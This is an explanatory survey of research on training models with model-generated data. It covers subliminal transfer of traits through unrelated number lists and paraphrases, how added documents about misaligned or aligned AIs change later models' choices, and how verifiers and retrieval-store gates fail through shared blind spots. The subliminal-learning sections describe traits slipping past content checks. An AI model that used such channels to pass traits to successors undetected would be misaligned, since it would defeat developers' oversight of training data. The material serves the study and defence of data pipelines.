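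Wang, Cai and colleagues also tried a remedy. The model wrote four continuations of each article, and a scoring rule rewarded fluency and similarity to the article's real continuation, with similarity weighted three times as heavily. The procedure also drew more data from the disadvantaged group. On the news task, it reduced bias more than accumulation or simpler ways of selecting answers. But the rule needs the real continuation, so the remedy depends on existing outside data.

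### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these tests involve traits that a reader could notice in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, saying that it loves cats. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and a "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may name the cat much more often than it did before training. In one of the repeats, which used wolves, the rate at which the student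 named the wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Whatever gives the teacher its trait also slightly shifts which numbers it chooses. If the student started from the same weights, the easiest way for training to reproduce those shifts is to move its weights in the teacher's direction, which also gives it the trait. A student that started from different weights can match the same numbers through other weight changes, which need not produce the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers.

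A shared starting point now seems to help transfer between models a great deal, but not to be required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of small models and counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than every untreated control. In the Pythia family, 97 per cent of students did so when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two shared initial weights but had seen their pre-training data in a different order, the figures were 47 per cent and six points. When both the weights and the order differed, they were 19 per cent and less than one point. Transfer was weak but detectable even between Pythia and OLMo.

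Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights. The effect was strongest when that addition was of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights, but in a model of only 160 million parameters. So the effect can occur without LoRA, but how often it would do so in a large model remains unclear.

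The trait fades slowly over several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three seed models to prefer owls and started a ten-generation chain from each. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained on numbers its predecessor had generated. The seed models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation, then by about a tenth of its value each generation, reaching 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These chains are not typical, because the researchers picked two of the three seed models for producing many usable number lists.

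Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls altogether, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving seed models. Adding one such model's shift to the untreated model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A score of zero on a behavioural test may therefore mean only that the prompts did not bring the trait out.

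A test can also miss transfer if it measures only the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's data can strengthen a related trait more than the teacher's own. If a teacher prefers emerald, for example, a tester should also measure the student's preference for other colours.

### What this means for a gate that reads content

A gate that checks each item has no basis for rejecting these number lists. If the verifier can't distinguish the lists from the model with the owl preference from other models' lists, it accepts both at the same rate, and that rate cancels out of the formula for gated output.

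Ordinary prose can also carry traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had a biased teacher paraphrase existing text and checked strictly that the meaning stayed the same. Training on paraphrases of unrelated text raised the students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and training on paraphrases of text that contradicted the preference raised it by 18.1 points. When models rephrase human documents for a training corpus, a rewrite can therefore be accurate in every sentence and still pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. So far the evidence comes from pairs in which the teacher and student were the same model.

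Scrambling the data does not reliably stop a trait from transferring. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that kept only the teacher's overall frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

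Tang and colleagues also tested distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next word, so there is no teacher-written text to inspect. The teacher's preferences passed to the student more consistently than through number lists, and with less training. When the researchers removed the names of animals from the calculation, the transfer shrank sharply but did not always disappear.

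*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking provenance and testing the model that generates the data. This would require knowing which model wrote each item and whether the next model shares that model's starting weights. If it does, passing a content check is weak evidence that the data are safe to train on.

### What a corpus teaches a model about AI

Openly stated content can also change a successor, even when it is a tiny part of the corpus. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of higher-quality data. One model received the ordinary mixture, and another received it with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received the ordinary mixture plus about 1 per cent of model-written documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs acted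 well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The added documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of them. The rest came from textbooks, and no added documents matched them.

| Model | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
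| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, whereas the effect of the bad examples was small and did not carry over. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI, which required a filter that flagged 9.3 per cent of the pre-training data.

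Much of the benefit survived later fine-tuning and DPO, which were the same for all the models. After this training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action on 9 per cent of the matched questions, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. Tice and colleagues mention other ways of adding such documents that did leave a lasting increase in misalignment.

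The study covered one generation of training, so it did not test a loop. Its questions measured which of two written actions a model picks, not what it would do with real tools. The documents were also plentiful for their subject, at about 2,800 per matched question, though they made up only about 1 per cent of the training tokens. A small share of a corpus can be a large share of its material on one topic, so whoever maintains the corpus needs to know the model-written share for each sensitive subject as well as for the whole.

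### Restarting from the initial model

The repeated-training results look less contradictory when grouped by set-up. None of the chains in this table had outside data after the first round.

| Experiment | Each round starts from | What steers the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, chat and documents | Initial model | Nothing | Mostly fades or holds |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Initial model | Newest answers always preferred | Growth nearly disappears |
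| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Latest model | Newest answers always preferred | Reliable growth for several traits |
| Vo and colleagues | Initial model | A filter that admits only numbers | Fades slowly |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, news | Initial model | A growing share of right-leaning articles | Moderate growth |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, news | Latest model | A growing share of right-leaning articles | Larger growth |

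Restarting helped in both direct comparisons and is the best-supported defence against traits that build up in the weights, but it did not stop the news bias. One likely reason is that Roe and colleagues installed traits that the initial model mostly lacked, so each restart moved the chain away from them. A bias that the initial model already has returns with each fresh copy. The first Llama model in the news study produced right-leaning text 56 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of its training articles leaned left. This is what one would expect if the base model leaned right from the start, though the classifier's errors could also explain it.

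These loops use no outside data, which makes them harsher than most real pipelines. But no judge selected for the traits in the restarted chains, whereas developers select model output all the time. A steady preference in how data is selected can keep favouring a trait even if every model starts from clean weights, so the reassuring results for unselected text should not be applied to a pipeline that uses a model as judge.

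Restarting removes improvements along with unwanted traits, so the developer has to teach the improvements again from stored data. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another, which would let a developer keep some of the gains.

The defence also requires an initial model free of the trait. Developers eventually replace their base models with new ones trained on more recent text, which includes output from the models they have been trying to control. If a trait enters during that training, as attitudes to AI did in the experiments of Tice and colleagues, every later restart from that model will bring it back.

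## Choosing what a gate checks against

Clean starting weights limit what builds up inside a model, but someone still has to decide which of its outputs enter the data. A gate filters them by comparing each one with something else, such as the result of a program run, a measurement or another model's opinion. Making the comparison stricter often achieves little, because a gate can remove only the errors that the information it checks against reveals. After many generations, the data may settle on whatever answers the gate's test favours.

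### Where the verifier's information comes from

Text that a computer can execute allows the firmest checks. A compiler confirms that a program is valid in its language, unit tests confirm that it gives the expected results on chosen inputs, and a proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. None of these shows that the program does what its user wanted or that the theorem captures the original question. For example, a program that merely stores the answers to its tests will pass them. Running the checks takes little more than computing time. Most of the work is in writing the tests or translating an argument into the checker's formal language, and most writing can't be translated at all.

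Measurement can settle a claim about the physical world, such as the depth of a river or the effect of a drug, but not a definition or a moral question. It can also show that the world has changed since anyone last wrote about it. A measurement holds only for the conditions in which it was taken. Measurement is often the slowest and most expensive check, so a keeper will usually have to reserve it for a sample of items or for important claims.

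Comparison with a source document takes much less work, especially when the item cites the passage it relies on. It can show that the item matches the source, but a faithful summary of a mistaken article will pass. If a model wrote the source, the source may itself be a product of the loop. The simplest versions of this check don't show that the meanings match. ROUGE-1, a common score for summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text, so "the mayor sued the builder" gets a perfect score against "the builder sued the mayor".

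Human reviewers can judge whether an answer is useful, fair or relevant, and they may know things that nobody has written down. But they can't vouch for facts outside their knowledge, and a tired reviewer may approve a fluent mistake. Each item also adds to the cost, which gives reviewers a reason to take shortcuts, as contractors did when they used AI to do their work for OpenAI.

A stronger model costs far less than a human checker and can catch many of a weaker model's errors. But its checks are limited by its own training, and greater ability doesn't guarantee better selection. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of selecting news summaries written by Llama-2 for use as training data. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but selected no better than chance. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own summaries, probably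 because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. It also chose from eight times as many articles as it had originally trained on, so the articles themselves supplied new information.

There may also be no stronger model to do the checking, as happens whenever developers of the most capable models use their newest one to write the data. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models as checkers of difficult mathematics. The weakest, Claude Sonnet 4, could not identify the errors in answers by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

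The last option is to check a model against itself. A developer can ask the same question many times and keep the most common answer, or keep the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. This requires only extra computing, and it catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next but not those the model makes consistently. For example, in a majority vote of 101 attempts at a question with two possible answers, the vote is right about 98 per cent of the time if the model is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if the model is right 40 per cent of the time.

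Feng and colleagues found that a model's own confidence can fail to identify the correct answers it produces. They trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 per cent. The model's single best guess was correct 20.2 per cent of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was correct for 60.4 per cent of the matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct for only 19.2 per cent.

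Asking a model to check and correct its own work can make the work worse. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), self-correction usually broke more answers than it fixed over repeated attempts, because the models flagged correct answers as well as wrong ones. Adding a confidence-based safeguard produced a net gain in nearly every round.

### When the writer and the gate miss the same errors

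Suppose a model writes 1,000 items, of which 700 are true and 300 are false. The gate passes 90 per cent of true items and 10 per cent of false ones, so it admits 630 true items and 30 false ones. Of the admitted items,

30 / (630 + 30) = 4.5 per cent

are false.

Now suppose the verifier shares the writer's blind spot on half of the false items. It treats those 150 items as if they were true and passes 90 per cent of them, or 135. It still passes 10 per cent of the other 150, or 15. The false share is then

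150 / (630 + 150) = 19 per cent.

Making this gate stricter barely helps. The table compares several changes, all with the same 1,000 candidates.

| Gate | False share of admitted items |
|---|---|
| No shared blind spot | 4.5% |
| Shared blind spot | 19.2% |
| Shared blind spot, but blocks every other false item | 17.6% |
| The same, but now passes only 60% of true items | 24.3% |
| No shared blind spot, but passes 80% of true and 20% of false items | 9.7% |

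Even if the gate rejects every error it can detect, 17.6 per cent of the items it admits are false. If a stricter gate also rejects true items that look unusual, that share rises, because the errors it shares with the writer still pass. The gate in the last row is worse at recognising both true items and ordinary false ones, yet the false share of what it admits is about half that of the second gate, because its mistakes are unrelated to the writer's.

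The same holds for adding a second gate that items must also pass. If the second gate has the same blind spot as the first but otherwise makes independent mistakes, the false share falls only from 19.2 to 17.8 per cent. If it shares no blind spot with the writer or the first gate, the false share falls to 2.6 per cent.

The difference grows over several generations. Suppose each new model reproduces the admitted data faithfully and its output passes through the same gate. The independent gate reduces the odds that an item is false ninefold each time, so the false share falls from 4.5 to 0.5 per cent in the second generation. The gate with the blind spot passes shared errors and true items at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 150 to 700 and the false share falls towards 17.6 per cent but no lower. Making this gate stricter towards the errors it can detect would only bring the data to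 that level sooner.

A keeper can miss such a blind spot by testing the gate on errors from other sources. The gate in the example might reject 90 per cent of errors planted by a person, but only half of this writer's errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, uses a better design. It tests whether a verifier accepts its own wrong answers more often than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier is and how convincing each writer's errors are. Testing with the writer's own errors matters even if the verifier has no self-preference, since it may lack the knowledge that would expose them.

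### How independent other models are

A verifier from another model family is usually a better choice than the writer itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

In the example above, the gain is 25 percentage points for the independent gate and 11 for the gate with the blind spot. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the writer and verifier came from different model families and the smallest when a model checked itself. Gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Verification helped most on mathematical and logical problems.

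The more problems a model solved, the more likely it was, as a verifier, to accept wrong answers from itself or its own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent models gain less from an extra check because they already check their work while answering. The team found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73 per cent of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for two older families. Errors that survive this first check are probably the ones the model is least able to detect.

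Different developers' models still share many errors, though. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. This sounds small, but the standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21),

which gives about 3.5 for ten judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would never bring it above 4.8. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between two systems, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis had ignored the shared errors.

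Even a different type of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, a cheaper kind of automated grader. One decision model's errors correlated with the language models' errors on six of seven sets of graded items, and the language models also made nearly all of the other decision model's confident errors. It is unclear why. The judges may have learned the same assumptions in training, or they may have applied the instructions too literally. The human raters also disagreed on some items, and if the human label is wrong, two judges that are both right will appear to share an error.

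Studies of forecasting can also overestimate shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known yes-or-no outcomes. It proposes overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architectures as causes. But it defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, both are off by 70 points in the same direction, even though neither has a blind spot. Showing that the models share a blind spot would require comparing them with forecasters who had the same information and did better.

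Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. This lets outside data inform the choice of verifier and takes much less work than checking every item by hand.

### Repeated rounds lead to the verifier's centre

The blind spot in the example keeps old errors in the data. A verifier with a slightly wrong idea of the truth can also introduce a new one. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove this for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y by multiplying each of its inputs x by a weight and adding the results. The true weights are θ*. The verifier favours its own weights, θc, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts an item if

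|y − x·θc| ≤ r × ‖x‖ + σc.

The left side is the distance between the item's answer and the verifier's prediction. On the right, ‖x‖ is the size of the input, r is the margin for error in the verifier's weights, and σc is the margin for ordinary noise. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The verifier's bias is the distance between θc and θ*. The verifier gives only a yes or no for each item and never reveals θc or r.

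Yi and colleagues also analyse a version with a single number, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model has to learn the average of a quantity whose true average is 100 and whose individual values have a standard deviation of 10. From 100 real measurements, the model's estimate is typically off by 1. The model then generates a very large number of values around its estimate. The verifier keeps those between 85 and 115, and the average of the kept values becomes the new estimate.

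If the estimate starts at 102, the verifier cuts off more high values than low ones, and the new estimate is about 101.1. If it starts at 98, the new estimate is about 98.9. Either way, the verifier removes 45 per cent of the error. Without a verifier, the generated values would average 102 or 98 again, apart from random variation.

If the verifier instead keeps values between 86 and 116, its centre is 101, and it pulls every estimate towards that. The random error still shrinks, but the new estimates now tend to be too high. Leaving out minor terms, Yi and colleagues' formula for the squared error after one round, in units of the squared standard deviation, is

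m₂/n₁ + m₁² + m₂²/n₀.

Here n₀ is the number of real measurements and n₁ the number of generated values that the verifier kept. The shift m₁ is how far one round moves an estimate that starts at the true value, and m₂ is the fraction of the random error that remains. With the range from 86 to 116, m₁ is 0.045 and m₂ is 0.55. If n₁ is very large, the verifier lowers the squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0050 for a model that began with 100 real measurements, but raises it from 0.0010 to 0.0023 for one that began with 1,000.

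Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases for repeated rounds, according to the verifier's bias. The table shows the typical error in each case, starting from 100 real measurements.

| Verifier | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (keeps 85 to 115) | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Mildly biased (keeps 86 to 116) | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
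| Strongly biased (keeps 95 to 125) | 1.0 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 10 |

The estimate keeps improving with an unbiased verifier, though even a perfect verifier and unlimited generated data can't complete the correction in one round. A strongly biased verifier makes the estimate worse from the start. The mildly biased case is the most realistic and the easiest to misjudge, because a developer who ran a single round would see a clear improvement and might conclude that more rounds would help. In this example, the estimate is best after the first round. Starting with fewer real measurements would make the gains last longer before reversing.

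The theorem gives the general result. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the model's weights and the verifier's centre is at most

ρ^(2k) × initial squared distance + a term for sampling error,

where ρ is a constant below 1. In the examples with a range 30 wide, ρ is 0.55. The sampling term disappears if the number of verified items per round keeps growing. The model then converges to the verifier's centre, wherever the truth is.

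A verifier's strictness affects ρ but not the centre. The estimate stops moving only when the verifier cuts equal amounts from both sides of the generated values, which happens at the middle of the accepted range, however wide it is. A stricter verifier cuts more in each round, so if it is biased, the estimate approaches the wrong value sooner. Suppose three verifiers are centred at 110 and the model starts with the correct estimate, 100. A verifier that keeps values from 99 to 121 moves the estimate to 109 in two rounds, and one that keeps 95 to 125 takes four. One that keeps 80 to 140 moves it only to 103.7 in ten rounds, but the estimate is still heading towards 110.

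A test with only one limit has no centre. Yi and colleagues prove that if the verifier rejects only values above some maximum, the estimate eventually falls below any given level. A gate that sets a minimum for confidence or polish but no maximum might similarly push text in one direction, although the theorem covers only the simple numerical case.

The proof assumes that the verifier never changes and that each round trains only on the latest verified items. A steady supply of outside data that the verifier had not filtered would counteract the pull towards the verifier's centre. Yi and colleagues also point out that linear regression has one correct set of weights, whereas a language may have no single true model.

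### What the verifiers in the experiments already knew

In 60-round simulations of the regression problem, the estimates behaved as the theorem predicts. Yi and colleagues then tried a more realistic task, generating handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits. In each round the generator produced new images, and a second network scored how real each one looked. The researchers then retrained the generator on the top 10 per cent of images for each digit. They selected within each digit because the easiest digits to generate would otherwise have dominated the data.

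The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality and is lower when generated images more closely resemble real ones. After 40 rounds of retraining with a verifier, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, repeated retraining severely degraded the images.

The result is impressive for a generator that had seen 500 real images, but the strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000, and its accept-or-reject decisions passed some of that information to the generator. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The experiment therefore shows that a gate can transmit information from outside data very effectively, but not that it can replace that data. Some of the remaining gap may also come from selection, since the verifier rejected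 unusual digits disproportionately often.

The news experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and ran for 15 rounds. Yi and colleagues first fine-tuned it on an eighth of the training set, which pairs articles with human-written summaries. In each round the model summarised the training articles, and they kept the eighth of its summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores against the human ones. The model improved in the early rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained on unfiltered summaries fluctuated around its starting score.

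They call this an oracle verifier because it had the reference answers. Here too, people had supplied the outside data in advance. Someone who already has all the reference summaries could simply train on them, but selection may still add something. In Feng and colleagues' similar experiment with Llama-2, a model trained on the best eighth of the generated summaries outscored one trained on all the human-written ones. ROUGE-1 was used both to select the summaries and to grade the result, so the higher score may partly reflect what the metric rewards.

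### How imperfect a verifier can be

Feng and colleagues' theory is more optimistic about imperfect verifiers than Yi and colleagues'. It concerns a classifier that learns to sort items into two classes from labels written by another model. Let p be the share of wrong labels, φ the share of correct labels that the verifier passes, and ψ the share of wrong labels that it passes. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if

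p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

When the share of wrong labels is above this breakdown point, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. Below it, correct labels are still the majority after filtering. For a verifier that passes 90 per cent of correct labels and 10 per cent of wrong ones, the breakdown point is 0.9. If 700 of 1,000 labels are wrong, this verifier keeps 270 correct labels and 70 wrong ones, so most of the remaining labels are correct.

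Yi and colleagues object that the theory treats wrong labels as random noise. Random errors are spread over many similar items, so the correct labels on those items can outweigh them. But a model's mistakes often concern the same subject, which may have no correct labels to offset them. In the earlier example, the gate with the blind spot passes half of all false items, which gives a breakdown point of 0.64. Only 30 per cent of the candidates are false, so the theorem would guarantee perfect accuracy if these errors were scattered at random. If they all concern one disease, the next model will still learn the wrong facts about it.

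The theory fit the eigenvalue task fairly well. Feng and colleagues made verifiers that kept every correct answer and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones. Without verification, training on 10 million generated examples, 50 times the size of the generator's original training set, still produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model began to beat the generator once the share of wrong answers kept fell to a little over half. Only about a third of the kept answers were correct at that point, so a model can still learn from a corpus with many errors, as long as the errors don't agree with one another.

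These verifiers had access to the correct answers and made mistakes at random, so their errors were independent by design. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the verifier was a slightly inaccurate model, and training on about 10,000 of the examples it selected gave better results than training on more. With more data, the trained model has less random error but also reproduces the verifier's consistent mistakes more closely.

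*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that the filter recognises correct answers perfectly but the outside source of new answers may be poor. In each round the model answers every question several times, and the filter keeps a correct answer if there is one. The questions the model failed go to the outside source, which gets at least a fraction β of them right. Its answers join the data without being filtered, and the next model trains on all the data collected so far.

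They prove that this procedure can reach any desired accuracy as long as β is above zero. To get all but a fraction ε of answers right, it needs at most about

(log(2/ε) + 2) / β + 1

rounds, if the outside answers have a total weight of ε in each round. Suppose the outside source is right only one time in ten and the target is 95 per cent accuracy. The formula gives 58 rounds, with about 170 attempts per question if there are 7,000 questions. The proof assumes that each model reproduces its training data exactly, so real training would need more. If the outside source is never right, no guarantee is possible, because a model that starts out wrong on every question gives the filter nothing to keep.

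Amin and colleagues tested the idea with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on school mathematics problems and short Python programs.

| Training | Mathematics, test accuracy | Python, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Five rounds on its own answers, unfiltered | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Five rounds on its own correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus weak outside answers | 44.6% | 32.8% |
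| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |

Using an exact filter alone produced a large gain instead of a decline. In mathematics, the result matched one round of training on human solutions. Adding the weak outside answers improved the mathematics results further but made little difference on the Python test, which had only 374 training problems.

In the Python results, filtering also made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but didn't enable it to solve more problems overall. Training on correct answers raised the success rate for a single attempt at the training problems from 22.7 to 62.6 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 69.8 to 69.0 per cent. With the weak outside answers, the share solved within 32 attempts rose to 84.0 per cent.

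The "outside" source in these tests was the original Gemma model, which made extra attempts at the problems the current model had failed. The researchers used known answers or tests to pick out its successes. If every attempt failed, they added a wrong answer. The new information therefore came largely from the answer key and the extra computing. This works well for arithmetic and code, but for a history of a small town, someone would first have to create the answer key.

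### Rewarding correctness or repeating what is common

Riis considers how different selection rules affect the structure of a whole body of text. Under "descriptive" publication, models publish whatever is typical of the existing record. They may plan ahead but apply no standard of quality. Under "normative" publication, they favour text that meets a criterion such as correctness or novelty.

For example, a model that predicts each digit from only the one before it can't learn the repeating pattern 001100110011… In this pattern, 0 and 1 are each followed by 0 half the time and by 1 half the time, so the model learns to write digits at random. If its output enters the record unfiltered, the pattern is gone after one generation, even though every pair of digits is as common as before. But half of all random three-digit strings fit the pattern, so a gate that favours those strings can keep the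 pattern in the record.

Riis proves that descriptive publication settles only on records with no structure beyond the range of the models' memory. Planning ahead then brings no benefit because there is nothing more to discover. Normative publication can preserve longer structure if the criterion requires it. In a numerical test with five symbols, the longer structure almost disappeared under the descriptive rule and persisted under the normative one, though the paper gives two different figures for how much remained. The results for normative publication apply to gradual rules, which give better text more weight, but not to every gate with a sharp cutoff.

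The criterion doesn't have to come from an experiment or any other observation of the world. Riis gives the example of a model that derives theorems from axioms and publishes only valid proofs. The rules of the formal system determine validity, so no model's habits can change it. By contrast, a filter that keeps text because a language model assigns it a high probability favours whatever is already common, including common mistakes.

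A correctness gate filters out errors, but it also removes dead ends and failed attempts, which Riis notes can be useful for learning how to debug a program or search for a proof. A model trained only on finished proofs gets no examples of how to recover from a wrong turn. To teach the next model that skill, whoever runs the gate will have to admit some failed attempts, labeled as failures.

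## Gating the documents that models consult

A grounding store can drift even if nobody retrains a model. Suppose an assistant summarises a council meeting, gets the budget wrong and saves the summary to the store. Later, another assistant searches for the budget, finds the summary and repeats the figure in a report, which also goes into the store. The next search finds two documents that agree. To correct the figure, an editor has to find both. A gate that rejects the summary avoids this work, but it can't catch entries that were true when admitted and became false later, so a store also needs checks after admission.

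### How a store comes to agree with itself

Suppose a store holds four entries about a question, three right and one wrong. Each time someone asks it, the search returns one entry at random, the model repeats it, and the answer joins the store. Across many such stores, the wrong share stays at 25 per cent on average, but in any single store the first few draws largely determine where it settles. The wrong answer ends up in the majority in one store in eight. If each store started with 30 right entries and 10 wrong ones, this would happen in fewer than one store in a thousand. Wrong answers are therefore most likely to become the majority on topics with few outside documents.

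Models usually read several passages before they answer. If a model reads three random entries and repeats what most of them state, it will be wrong 35 per cent of the time when 40 per cent of the entries are wrong, and 65 per cent of the time when 60 per cent are. Reading more entries helps when most are right, but it also works against corrections, because one accurate new entry among twenty outdated ones will always be in the minority.

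Many real search systems turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Shang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) criticize standard retrieval in *HEPUKE* for treating this similarity as a sign of how good the evidence is, since a passage can share a question's vocabulary and still be unsuitable or untrustworthy.

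If a search system also favours the way models write, it will speed up the drift. Suppose models wrote half of the passages in a store, and the system returns those passages 1.5 times as readily as human ones. Then 60 per cent of what the next model reads is model-written, and its answer adds to the model-written half of the store. A keeper can measure this bias by having a model rewrite a sample of human passages without changing their meaning or length, putting both versions in a test store, and counting how often the rewrite ranks above the original. An unbiased system would rank the rewrite higher about half the time. The result holds only for that search system and that model's style, so the keeper should repeat the test after changing either.

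### The steps of a write-time gate

A write-time gate checks an entry before it joins the store. A full one works in this order:

1. Record who or what wrote the entry, when, and which earlier entries it draws on.
2. Look for duplicates. Five rewrites of one claim can fill every place in a list of search results and look like five sources.
3. Compare each claim with the passage that is supposed to support it.
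4. Run anything a computer can run, such as code or a calculation.
5. Admit the entry, reject it, or refer it to a person.

Shang and colleagues built a store of this kind for agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps. The agents write data analyses for BESIII, a particle physics experiment in Beijing. The store starts with 500 programs that experts wrote in a language designed for such analyses. When an agent adds a program, the system records the agent's version, the time and the earlier programs the agent drew on, so a reader can trace every entry back to a human-written one.

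A new program then must pass two gates. The validation gate checks that the program follows the language's grammar and, where the software supports it, completes a dry run. The deduplication gate compares the program's structure with that of existing programs, ignoring variable names and the order of steps where order makes no difference. If an existing program has the same structure and a very similar description, the gate rejects the new one, because duplicates would skew later searches.

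Neither gate can verify that the physics is right, so the system adds a confidence score, which is higher when an earlier program makes the model less uncertain about what to write. In a test on 200 analyses, raising the minimum score from 0.5 to 0.7 cut admissions from 191 to 39 and lowered the average structural match with the experts' own programs from 0.93 to 0.89. In many of the highest-scoring candidates, the model had copied details from an earlier program that were unsuited to the new task.

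Shang and colleagues got better results from a gate that set a maximum confidence score as well as a minimum. It admitted 183 programs with an average match of 0.95 and rejected 16 with very high confidence scores, whose average match was 0.57. In a store that models both read and write, high confidence may only mean that the model relied heavily on an earlier entry. However, the researchers set the limits on the same data they used for the test, and they examined single admissions rather than a store that grew over time.

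Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Compiled Memory*, describe a gate for lessons instead of documents. Their system, Atlas, compares an agent's answers with reference answers and writes down what the agent should do differently. For example, when the agent has to find which state's law governs a contract, one lesson tells it to stop copying before the clause about courts. The gate has three steps:

- It rejects a lesson whose similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.92.
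- A model chooses between accepting the lesson, rejecting it, merging it with another and marking it for review. If the model fails to give a verdict, the lesson goes to review.
- The lesson must share at least two significant words with the episode it came from.

The last step catches lessons about something that never happened, but it can't catch bad advice. A lesson that told the agent to include the clause about courts would share just as many words with the episode.

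Atlas also keeps a confidence value for each lesson, which starts at 0.5. After a corroboration, the new value is

1 − 0.3 × (1 − old value),

and after a contradiction it is 0.7 times the old value. Lessons reach the agent's instructions at 0.85, so one corroboration is enough. A second one raises the value to about 0.96. A contradiction then lowers it to 0.67, but a single further corroboration brings it back to 0.90.

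This rule is reasonable in Atlas because the corroborations are based on reference answers, but it would be dangerous in a store where models corroborate one another. The mistaken budget summary and the report based on it would count as two separate sources, and the gate would accept the figure. A gate that counts support should count independent origins, which it can do only if it has recorded each entry's sources.

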